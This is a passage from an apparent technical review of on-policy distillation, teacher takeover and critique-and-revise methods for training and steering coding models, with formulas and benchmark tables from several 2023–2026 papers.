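The table has no top-K result for GLM-4.5-Air because that run collapsed. The student began to repeat itself, and the repetition grew worse while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone did not reveal the failure. Training the same student with the same teacher on the sampled-token loss produced no repetition.

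He, Chen and colleagues trace a possible cause to the arithmetic of their top-K loss:

L = Σ p̄(v) × [log p(v) − log q(v)], summed over the K scored tokens

Here p̄ is the student's probability rescaled so that the K values add up to 1. The p inside the logarithm is not rescaled, so the student can lower the loss just by moving probability to tokens outside the K, where no teacher score restrains it. If the student halves its probability for every one of the K tokens, p̄ stays the same but each logarithm falls by 0.69, and so does the loss. The full sum prevents this because the probabilities of all the tokens always add up to 1.

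The team demonstrates the effect in a constructed example where the loss covers only two of the vocabulary's 102 tokens. The teacher puts 90% of its probability on those two and the student starts with 80%, so the student should move probability towards them. Instead, after 40 updates with the top-K loss, the student's probability on the other tokens rises from 20% to 45.6%. The loss falls from −0.12 to −0.50, while the true divergence from the teacher grows from 0.05 to 0.43. On the same example, the average sampled-token update reduces the probability on the other tokens to 14% and the divergence to 0.01.

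This example explains how a loss can fall while a student gets worse, but it doesn't prove that this is why GLM-4.5-Air failed. It involves no text generation, so it can't reproduce the repetition. The Qwen student also trained with the top-K loss, and it improved. The researchers speculate that GLM-4.5-Air was more vulnerable because it more often chose tokens to which its teacher gave much lower probability than it did, so the updates had more probability to push away.

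Meng and colleagues describe a different top-K loss that rescales both models' probabilities. Halving the student's probabilities then has no effect on the loss, but the loss also ignores how much probability lies outside the K tokens. Their correction scores the K tokens without rescaling and adds the sampled-token term whenever the student writes a token outside the set. The resulting gradient equals the full-vocabulary gradient on average, and the correction adds at most about 6% to the training time. In mathematics, a 4B student averaged 45.1% over seven benchmarks with the correction, against 40.7% with either the top-K or the sampled-token loss. On three code benchmarks, the gains were only 0.7 points over the top-K loss and 1.5 points over the sampled-token loss.

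### Shrinking models and merging them

Developers of released models use on-policy distillation for two purposes. The older one is to make small models from large ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the flagship models, including two of reinforcement learning. The smaller models skip these stages and learn from the larger ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) adopts the same procedure and describes it in two phases. The small model first copies teachers' responses to acquire basic reasoning, then writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them.

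According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distillation took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage process and gave better results. Pass@1 and pass@64 both rose, so the small models did more than become consistent on problems they could already solve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, of 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation and 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. This reduction in compute depends on already having a trained teacher.

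The newer purpose is to merge several models of similar size. One reason to do this, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), is that different kinds of coding work need conflicting training signals. For example, fixing a repository requires long chains of edits checked by tests, while designing a web page requires taste and often starts from a vague request. Kuaishou, the Chinese video company that developed the KAT-Coder-V2 coding agent, therefore trained five separate experts for software engineering, web pages, the command line, web search and general tasks, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

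To combine the experts, a single student attempts tasks from all five areas. For each task, the expert that performs best on it becomes the teacher and scores the student's tokens. The student also receives a reward for completing the task. The report argues against averaging the experts' weights because that makes the model forget skills. Its description of the method says the merged model performs slightly worse than the separate experts because of limited capacity and interference between areas, although its introduction calls the merger "lossless". The merged model resolves 79.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

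*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies more heavily on distillation. Its developers trained specialists with fine-tuning and GRPO, then entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers and used the full vocabulary to compute the divergence more faithfully, despite the extra computing resources required. The survey also describes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, whose specialist teachers supply token-by-token rewards that the developers can mix with outcome rewards. GLM-5 also uses on-policy distillation, with an earlier version of itself as the teacher.

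The specialists can also cover non-technical skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an expert in reasoning and agent tasks with one trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Developers can train and test each expert separately, and the expert that matches the type of task then scores the attempt.

In all these mergers, each teacher is better than the student in its own area because of earlier training, much of which used rewards from tests or other graders. Distillation combines the teachers' skills in one model. This is a considerable practical success, but it is not evidence that token scores can replace the tests and graders used to train the teachers.

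### Too little common ground

A strong teacher can still be a poor scorer for a particular student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* links failed distillation to low overlap between the tokens to which the two models assign high probability. The reverse-KL formula suggests why low overlap would be a problem. If the student almost never writes what the teacher would, nearly every score lowers the probability of what it wrote, and its attempts seldom contain a better alternative for the teacher to reward.

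When a student's attempts differ too much from the teacher's, the usual remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions first. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics with a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student that had received no instruction training. With on-policy distillation alone, the student's accuracy was 14.7% after 120 updates and 22.3% after 200. When the student was first fine-tuned on 95 million tokens of teacher-written solutions, it reached 21.6% after only 20 updates of on-policy distillation. By update 240, the two approaches had reached about the same accuracy. The initial mismatch with the teacher slowed the student in this case but did not limit the accuracy it eventually reached.

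Counting the tokens that two models' top-token lists share can understate how much the models agree. In SWE-OPD, the two Qwen models' lists of the 128 most likely tokens had only 62% of their entries in common, yet the student's top four tokens covered 98.4% of the teacher's probability. The lists differed mainly in tokens that neither model was likely to write, and raising the list length K from 128 to as much as 1,024 brought no consistent benefit.

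Early gains from on-policy distillation may not last. In an experiment in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6B student learned logic puzzles from an 8B teacher. Plain on-policy distillation helped at first, but the student's performance collapsed midway through training. It then recovered but stayed below the teacher's.

### Letting the teacher take over

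Long tasks bring a further difficulty. The method's main attraction is that the student learns from situations its own attempts lead to, but the teacher would never have got into some of them. Suppose an agent misreads an issue and rewrites the wrong function, which causes a new error elsewhere. The teacher now assigns probabilities to ways of continuing from this mistake, and it may favour a sensible repair of the new error when the agent should undo its edit. As such errors build up, the attempt can drift still further from anything the teacher would produce.

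DTDD (Divergence-Triggered Dynamic Distillation) is a remedy proposed in October 2026. During training, it measures how much the student and teacher disagree, averaged over each action. For a coding agent, an action consists of some reasoning and a tool call. Averaging over many tokens makes a false alarm less likely than relying on a single surprising token. When the disagreement passes a threshold, the system discards the student's action, and the teacher writes a replacement and completes the rest of the task. The student learns from the teacher's scores on the part the student wrote and learns to imitate the part the teacher wrote. During testing, the student works without the teacher.

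This method combines on-policy and off-policy distillation. The student learns to imitate text written by the teacher, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but that text starts from the student's own mistake. The training data therefore includes examples of recovering from mistakes, which datasets of clean, successful runs lack.

He, Li and colleagues tried this on programming problems, with a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student that had already been fine-tuned. They tested two thresholds. The teacher wrote 2.8% of the training tokens at the stricter one and about half at the looser one. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench and on problems like those in training, both at the update where light takeover did best and at the last update that all versions share.

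| Method | Similar problems, update 60 | LiveCodeBench, update 60 | Similar problems, update 130 | LiveCodeBench, update 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation alone | 26.0% | 41.7% | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| With light takeover (2.8% of tokens) | 36.7% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 38.4% |
| With heavy takeover (about 50%) | 27.3% | 37.4% | 19.8% | 36.5% |
| The teacher itself | 63.2% | 58.1% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

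The paper's main reported gain for code is 4.1 points, from 36.5% to 40.6%, averaged over the two kinds of problem. This compares each method at its best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using the same scores they report, so both scores are inflated. By update 130, the average advantage had shrunk to one point. Light takeover still led on problems similar to the training data but had fallen almost four points behind on LiveCodeBench. Each result comes from a single training run. For code, the evidence supports a temporary benefit from occasional takeover, but not a lasting one on unfamiliar problems.

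Heavy takeover did worse on average than no takeover at both checkpoints, even though the teacher was far better than the student. The researchers think heavy takeover replaced too much of the student's own practice. In mathematics, however, the untrained student benefited from starting with takeovers in about 90% of its attempts, because it had few useful habits to preserve. It reached 21.3% accuracy at around update 70, compared with update 180 without takeover, though both versions finished near 22%.

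Takeover also stabilized training on very long mathematical solutions. With a limit of 15,360 tokens, plain distillation became unstable late in the run. The gradient norm, which measures the size of updates, peaked at 12.0, and the share of the student's attempts that hit the limit peaked at 52%. With takeover, those peaks were 1.4 and 32%. But accuracy stayed within a point of plain distillation. Capping each token's score at plus or minus 1 also removed the spikes, and it is a much less demanding option for developers who only want stability.

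Takeover also demands more of the teacher than scoring does, because the teacher must be able to finish the task from the point the student has reached. In a simulated online shop whose catalogue differed from the one the teacher had trained on, the teacher succeeded on 18.7% of tasks and the student trained by plain distillation on 21.2%. Adding takeover cut the student's success rate to 11.6%. A weaker supervisor would usually also be worse at the task than its student. It could still score the student's tokens, which is the main subject of *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, but the student would gain little from having it take over.

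## When do a stronger model's critiques teach, and when do they hand over the answer?

A teacher that takes over a task must be able to finish it, while a critic only has to point out what is wrong and leave the fix to the coder. But a critic that is good at programming can also put the corrected code in its advice. In the interval example, a description of the bug and the corrected line would both lead to a passing program, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the critic gave good guidance or just supplied the answer.

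### Fixing some programs and breaking others

In the usual critique-and-revise loop, the critic reads the problem, the coder's draft and sometimes test results, then writes a critique that the coder uses to revise the draft. The loop repeats until the critic approves the program or it reaches the round limit.

A revision can break a program that was already correct. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe a critic by two rates. Let c be the chance that a correct program stays correct after a round, and w the chance that a wrong program gets fixed. If a share a of the programs is correct before the round, the share afterwards is

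a′ = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a coder starts at a = 0.10 with a good critic, for which c = 0.9 and w = 0.3. After one round its accuracy is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.36, and after two it is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.516. Accuracy stops moving when a′ = a. Solving a = a × c + (1 − a) × w for a gives the limit

a* = w / (1 − c + w)

which here is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by c − w, or 0.6 in this case. A poorer critic, with c = 0.7 and w = 0.15, has a limit of only 0.33.

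The limit matters most when the coder is already good. Even if its rates were the same for both coders, the poorer critic would help one that starts at 10% but lower one that starts at 50% to 42.5% in a single round.

Xie and colleagues also measured how often real critiques fix and break programs. The table shows their results for GPT-4o advising the 32B model Qwen2.5-Coder, without access to tests. MBPP+ is a set of short Python exercises. The values of c, w and the limit follow from the one-round results.

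| Benchmark | Before | Fixed | Broken | After one round | c | w | Limit | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.9% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 10.7% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 17% | 12.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 32.3% | 0.98 | 0.03 | 65% | 32.9% |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 77.5% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 76% | 74.6% |

On MBPP+ the coder starts above its limit, and the critiques make it worse, as the formula predicts. GPT-4o is no better than Qwen2.5-Coder at these exercises, so this isn't really supervision by a stronger model. On CodeContests, where GPT-4o scores 20.6% by itself, the critiques help.

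The model overestimates scores in later rounds. With constant rates, five rounds would bring the coder to about 15% on CodeContests and 39% on LiveCodeBench, well above the measured scores. This is probably because the easy bugs get fixed first, so w falls as the loop continues.

Qwen2.5-Coder reached 11.8% on CodeContests after one round of criticising its own drafts with access to test results, which was better than it did with GPT-4o's critiques and no test results. If tests can confirm that a program is correct, the loop can stop there, so c and the limit both become 1, however small w is. It then matters how quickly the loop reaches a correct program, so a revision is worth making only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt at the same problem.

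### Better feedback, or a look at the answer?

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiment on this question in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, and they gave the critic the tests. They had a model write several programs, ran them, and asked for an explanation of each failure and then a repair. They compared the results with the same number of fresh attempts. GPT-4 gained little from explaining its own failures on a set of contest and interview problems. Ten drafts with one repair each solved about 5% more problems than 20 fresh attempts, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved about 3% fewer than 22 fresh attempts.

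When a stronger model explained a weaker model's failures (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for Code Llama, GPT-4 for GPT-3.5), the weaker model scored higher at every budget than it did with self-repair or fresh attempts. This suggests that poor diagnosis had held the weaker models back more than an inability to carry out repairs.

Human feedback raised the success rate further. Sixteen programmers wrote 80 explanations, two for each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's own. Olausson and colleagues checked whether the programmers had supplied the code, and found pseudocode or Python in only 2 of their 80 explanations. Accuracy is a more plausible cause, since 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the human ones.

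Later experiments show how much a critic gains from seeing the solution. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,914 wrong programs and gave five models one chance to repair each. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of critique, one with access to the correct program and one without.

| Feedback | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Critique by a model that had seen the correct program | 62.9% |
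| Test results | 57.9% |
| A fixed message that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Output of a code-checking tool | 49.2% |
| Critique by a model that had not seen the correct program | 48.8% |

GPT-4o-mini moved from last place to first as a critic when it could see the answer. Without the answer, its advice was worse than a message with no diagnosis. Its top score in this table reflects better information rather than greater capability, since it was probably weaker than most of the models it advised. Rounds after the second or third added little, in line with the falling w on CodeContests.

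An experiment with a stronger critic has the same problem. In *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared each draft with the correct code and then advised the coder, for up to ten turns. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use many libraries, CodeLlama-7B rose from 21.8% to 55.2%, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 35.2% to 83.1%, and the original GPT-4 from 46.0% to 92.5%. At the time, no model had solved more than 51.1% of these tasks in one attempt. Ten attempts would have helped any coder, but GPT-4o probably could not have guided another model to 92.5% without seeing the correct code.

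Han and colleagues checked that the advice did not leak the reference code, and chose GPT-4o partly because it was good at avoiding such leaks. But a critic can also give away a solution in prose. "Sort by the second column, drop the duplicates and return a tuple" contains no code, yet it may leave the coder with little to do except translate it into code.

The fix rate w depends on the coder as well as the critic. When GPT-4o explained security flaws to several models, *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found signs that the more capable models made better use of the same explanations. A critic that works well with one coder may therefore do little for another.

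### Steering an agent or dictating its patch

The most direct evidence on copying comes from *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which paired coding agents with Claude Opus 4.6 as a critic that had neither the tests nor the human fix. An agent had up to 150 steps to resolve a repository issue from SWE-bench Verified. Every five or ten steps, Opus read the task, the record so far and its own earlier advice. It checked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and wrote a critique. The critique went into the agent's context, while the agent's weights stayed fixed.

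The team used two versions of the critic's instructions. The detailed version let Opus recommend specific actions. The high-level version prohibited code, commands, technical approaches and even hints about where in the code to look. It also asked Opus to keep its advice to a sentence or two and to assume the agent was on track unless there was clear evidence otherwise.

| Agent | No critic | High-level advice | Detailed advice |
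|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 26.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 38.2% | 48.0% |

The detailed advice was much more effective, but the agents often copied it. In a sample of 50 tasks with advice every five steps, the agents resolved 32 with detailed advice and 22 with high-level advice. With detailed advice, they copied more than 30% of the final patch's lines from the critic in 23 tasks, compared with one task with high-level advice. On average, 32% of a patch's lines were copies with detailed advice and 1% with high-level advice.

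In two cases, the agent relied on Opus's critique for the answer. In an issue from the web framework Django, Opus wrote out the faulty function and a corrected version. The agent reproduced both over its next three messages, and its patch passed. In an issue from the documentation tool Sphinx, Opus suggested either changing some existing classes or adding a new one. The agent chose the new class and wrote 46 lines around it, but its patch failed. The human fix contains no such class. The agent couldn't identify which of Opus's two suggestions was right.

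High-level advice still tripled Qwen3-32B's score with almost no copying, so a stronger critic can do more than supply patches. The share of patches that changed at least one of the right files rose from 49.2% to 67.8%, as we would expect if the advice helped the agent abandon bad leads. But the copying measure only counts lines of code, so it would miss a critique that describes the whole fix in words. The critic was instructed not to do this, but the instructions may not always have worked.

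Advice from Opus is also expensive. High-level advice raised Qwen3-32B's average cost per task from about $0.05 to $0.27, and detailed advice raised it to $0.34. Someone who can afford Opus as a critic could also consider having it do the task itself.

### Small critics with a large teacher

Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained cheaper critics to imitate Opus. They ran two agents on 500 training tasks, drawn from the same projects as SWE-bench but with different issues, and collected high-level critiques from Opus every five steps. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the critiques, whether or not the agent eventually resolved the issue.

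In a second stage of training, the 4B critic wrote ten critiques at each point in a new set of attempts, and Opus picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the probability of the best critique relative to the worst.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B critic, fine-tuned | 4B critic, fine-tuned + DPO | 8B critic, fine-tuned |
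|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The trained critics helped all six agents, including GPT-OSS-120B, which is 30 times the size of the 4B critic. The scores are slightly inflated because each is the better of two runs with different intervals between critiques, but the largest gains are far too big to come from picking the better run.

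Some of the improvement has little to do with understanding code. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36.0% of its runs. After step 100, the critic's instructions include a reminder that unsubmitted work will be lost, and even the untrained 4B critic raised submissions to 70.4%. With this agent, the untrained critic improved the resolve rate by 8.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the fully trained 4B critic. More frequent submission doesn't explain the gain for GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted a patch in 95.2% of runs. The untrained critic lowered that model's resolve rate by 3.6 points, while the trained one raised it by 14.4.

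The small critics learned to recognise errors better than they learned to advise on them. After fine-tuning, their error labels agreed fairly well with Opus's, with an average F1 score of 0.74 out of 1, and 0.91 for repeated steps. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then judged the advice in 132 critiques and rated 67% of Opus's advice as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the fine-tuned critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's advice was broadly right but too vague, and 18% was wrong. DPO was meant to correct this weakness.

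Detailed critiques also lost their large advantage over high-level ones when small critics wrote them instead of Opus. An 8B critic trained on detailed critiques raised Qwen3-32B to 12.6%, while one trained on high-level critiques raised it to 13.8%. For Qwen3-Next, the scores were 24.6% and 25.2%. These differences are small, but both favor high-level critiques. A detailed critique dictates the patch, so it works only if the critic can write that patch.

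The trained critics did not always keep to high-level advice either. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, one gave the agent good strategic advice, which was to bypass a missing dependency and read the source code directly, but then gave a file and line as the location of the problem. In another task, the critic intervened 13 times, repeating much the same advice after the agent had stopped acting on it.

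A 4B model improving a 120B agent is weak-to-strong supervision during the task, but the critic learned its skill from Opus, which wrote its training examples and chose between its drafts. The untrained 4B critic is closer to a weak supervisor working alone, and its effect ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 8.2. The trained critic's results show that a small model can deliver part of a strong model's guidance with little compute. They don't show where such guidance could come from if no stronger model existed. Critics trained without a stronger teacher provide more direct evidence on that question.

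*SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a stronger teacher with tests. Its 7B critic began as a model for writing mathematical proofs and learned from 528 critiques based on DeepSeek-V3's. Reinforcement learning then rewarded critiques that led the coder to a revision that passed the tests. The critic lists what a program must do and which requirements the draft misses, rather than writing code. It raised the coder's score on LiveCodeBench from 20.6% to 39.4%. Reflexion, an existing method in which a model comments on failed attempts in ordinary prose, reached 36.6%, so most of the gain was available without the specially trained critic.

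### Repairs as training data

Handing over the answer is less of a problem during training. If the student later solves new problems without the teacher, it can't copy the teacher's answers, so any improvement must be in its weights.

*Personalised Distillation* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the student's own failures. ChatGPT first wrote about 10,000 small programming tasks with solutions and test inputs. The student attempted each task. When a program failed, ChatGPT received the error message and had to write a repair as close as possible to the student's code. The researchers trained the student on the repairs that passed the tests. For one student, the 6B model CodeGen-mono, 6,500 failed attempts yielded about 3,300 usable repairs for $5.50.

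As in DTDD, the teacher writes the text but starts from the student's own work. To isolate the effect of the repairs, the researchers trained other copies of the student on ChatGPT's original solutions to the same tasks. The scores are pass@1 on new problems:

| Training data | HumanEval, 6B | HumanEval, 16B | MBPP, 6B | MBPP, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's solutions to all 10,000 tasks | 32.4% | 34.0% | 43.1% | 48.9% |
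| ChatGPT's solutions to the tasks with usable repairs | 31.7% | 36.7% | 43.6% | 46.3% |
| ChatGPT's repairs for those tasks | 34.6% | 37.7% | 45.5% | 47.7% |

The repairs beat the ready-made solutions by 1.1 to 3.0 points when the tasks were the same. They also beat the full set of solutions, which was at least three times as large, in three of the four comparisons. The exception may be partly due to overlap between training and test problems. The full set contained a close match for 18% of MBPP's test problems, compared with about 8% for the repairs.

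Repairs of one student's mistakes work less well for training a different student. In a version of the method that trained on both repairs and original solutions, the 16B student scored 36.4% on HumanEval with data built from its own mistakes and 33.0% with data built from the 6B student's. On MBPP, it scored 51.4% and 43.2%, respectively. A repair is apparently most useful when it starts from something the student would write.

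The researchers' method of checking the repairs has a weakness. ChatGPT proposed the test inputs, and the expected outputs came from running ChatGPT's own solutions. If a solution was wrong, a repair had to reproduce the same behaviour to pass. Only the final scores on HumanEval and MBPP come from tests that ChatGPT had no part in writing.

### Hints with the solution masked

A teacher can also turn a repair into a hint, or tip, for the next attempt. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*TIPCODER*, 2026) trained a 4B model to write tips before a coder starts work. To create the training data, Gemini 3 Pro first debugged difficult problems over up to three turns. The researchers masked the code and tests in the record and had Gemini write a tip from the rest. They kept a tip only if a student model that had failed the problem could solve it with the tip. If the tip didn't work, Gemini could revise it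 up to twice. This left 2,126 pairs of problems and tips.

Masking removes the code but not always the idea behind the solution. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the longest stretch of text with no repeated character. The tips drawn from the masked record recommend a sliding window and a dictionary of each character's latest position, which is most of the algorithm. Keeping only the tips that lead to success may favour such giveaways, since a tip that contains the method is more likely to work.

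The leak does less damage in the final system because the 4B model has to write tips for problems whose solutions it hasn't seen. After fine-tuning, it was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for how much each tip raised the coder's pass rate. A tip for a problem the coder could already solve got no reward, and one that lowered the pass rate got a negative one.

At test time the coder writes one program with the tip and one without it, and a separate 32B model picks the one it rates higher. It picked the program written with the tip in 2,187 of 6,504 trials. In these cases, the tip had turned a failure into a success 310 times and a success into a failure 117 times, for a net gain of 193 programs, or about 3 percentage points. In one of the harmful cases, the tip was to ignore capitalisation, which the problem did not require.

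The trained tips account for only part of the gain. DeepSeek-Coder-7B averaged 53.8% over three benchmarks with a single program and 56.5% when the selector chose between two ordinary attempts. The average rose to 59.4% when the second attempt used tips from an untrained model, and to 61.2% when it used the trained tips. Training on Gemini's hints and the later rewards therefore added 1.8 points of the 7.4-point gain.

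### Taking the critic away

Any reported gain from critiques should first be shown to exceed the gain from extra attempts alone. İşcan (2026) made this comparison carefully in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, using coding models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters. In 290 cases where a model had failed a problem eight times, he gave it four more attempts under several conditions. The feedback consisted of facts from running the program, with no critic involved.

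| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice in the same format as real feedback | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The facts only made up for the harm of showing the model its own failed code, though without the first row they would appear to have more than tripled its success. The advantage of real facts over generic advice is uncertain because it reversed in a small separate sample. Larger coding models may respond differently, but the same controls would work for them.

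The next step is to test the critic's advice with the code removed. Gandhi and colleagues came close to this with their two sets of instructions. With high-level advice, Qwen3-32B kept 18.0 of the 31.8 points it gained from detailed advice, and Qwen3-Next kept 18.2 of 28.0. But the high-level instructions also made the advice shorter and more cautious. In a cleaner test, Opus would write one detailed critique, and researchers would delete the code from a copy and give each version to the same agent. Deleting the code wouldn't remove a solution written in prose. To check for one, researchers could give the code-free copy to a coder without the problem statement. If the coder can still write the patch, the critique contained the answer.

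Researchers can only tell whether the coder has learned anything by testing it on new problems without the critic. *Personalised Distillation* tested its student models without ChatGPT, so their gains came from what they had learned. Qwen3-32B's weights never changed, so its score returns to 8.8% without Opus.

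## Can a weaker critic improve a stronger coder?

A critic can make a coder worse, and the risk grows with the coder's skill. The good critic from the two-rate model keeps 90% of correct programs correct (c = 0.9) and gets 30% of wrong ones fixed (w = 0.3). If the coder is right 80% of the time, the critic has four correct programs to break for every wrong one to fix, and accuracy falls to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.78, a loss of two points.

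With a as the coder's accuracy before the round, criticism helps only if

(1 − a) × w > a × (1 − c)

The left side is the share of programs the critic fixes, and the right side is the share it breaks. If the coder is right half the time, a critic that fixes 30% of the wrong programs can break up to 30% of the correct ones without lowering accuracy. That limit falls to 7.5% when the coder is right 80% of the time and to 1.6% at 95%, so the critic of a very strong coder mainly needs to leave correct programs alone.

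The two rates can also get worse as the coder improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong models' wrong answers are harder to detect, because an early mistake carries through a consistent argument, whereas weak models often contradict themselves. This would lower w, and c may fall too. In *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol advised several coding agents. With its advice, the stronger agents solved more tasks that they had always failed alone, but they also failed more tasks that they had always solved, possibly because they act more readily on both good and bad advice.

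A critic can predict failure accurately and still make an agent perform worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a 0.6B model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given a failing and a succeeding example, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several documents, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% or lower, while GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points. For a third agent, interventions at random moments did about as much damage as the critic's.

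The break-even condition predicted where the critic would help. Qwen3-8B failed 89% of a pilot set of tasks in a simulated household. Interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, so they should raise the success rate when the failure rate is above 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. On the full set, the best method raised the model's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. None of these tasks involved programming, and the critic gave no specific advice, but the same arithmetic applies to code.

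### Learning to criticise from test results

Xie and colleagues trained a critic to improve both rates without a stronger model to imitate. Their method, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), uses one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the coder and trains another as the critic. They trained it on 18,820 contest problems with tests.

In the first stage, the coder writes a program, a sandbox runs it against the tests, and the critic receives a hint based on the result. If the program fails only some tests, the hint gives a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashes, the hint gives the error and the code that caused it. If it fails every test, the hint recommends starting over, and if it passes, the hint recommends brief praise. The critic uses the hint to write a critique but is told not to mention it. The researchers discard critiques that mention the hint anyway,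 then fine-tune the critic to produce the rest from the problem and the program alone.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The critic writes eight critiques of the same draft, and the coder, whose weights stay fixed, revises the draft once for each. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge whether the critique is accurate or well written. GRPO then makes the successful critiques more likely.

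At test time the critic receives no test results. A new programming problem often comes without a full set of tests, so a critic that depended on them would be of limited use. Withholding the results also makes the experiment more informative, because any improvement must come from what the critic learned in training. Stopping doesn't depend on test results either, since each critique ends with a verdict and the loop stops when the verdict is "correct".

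The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the coder. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After the first stage | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| Untrained, but shown test results | 3.88% | 0.00% | 11.76% |

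After the first stage of training, the critic's feedback led the coder to fix more programs but also to break more, so the coder did no better than with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then cut the breakage by more than two thirds. The fully trained critic did as well without tests as the untrained critic did with tests.

### How much weaker was the critic?

Xie and colleagues then gave the same critic a different coder, GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training.

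| Critic for GPT-4o | CodeContests, one round | Five rounds | LiveCodeBench, one round | Five rounds | MBPP+, one round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | – | 32.32% | – | 77.67% | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 19.52% | 35.36% | 35.54% | 76.67% | 76.08% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 20.61% | 34.82% | 35.18% | 77.41% | 76.61% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.03% | 25.45% | 33.39% | 34.11% | 77.83% | 77.94% |

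On CodeContests, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score by 2.4 points in one round and 4.8 in five. Extra attempts can't explain the gain, because five rounds of GPT-4o's own criticism left its score where it started. The break-even condition explains why the trained and untrained critics had different effects. In the one-round results, the untrained critic has c = 0.81 and w = 0.04, which gives a limit of 19%, just below GPT-4o's starting score. The trained critic has c = 0.88 and w = 0.06, which gives a limit of 34%.

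The results were worse on the other two benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained one did, and on MBPP+ it hardly changed the score. These benchmarks are also poor tests of weak supervision, because the critic's base model does about as well on them as GPT-4o. CodeContests is the only one of the three with a large gap between critic and coder.

So the case for weak critics here rests on one small benchmark. The percentages are consistent with 165 CodeContests problems run five times, so the 4.8-point gain would be about eight problems. By the same reasoning, the trained critic's shortfall on LiveCodeBench is about two problems out of 112.

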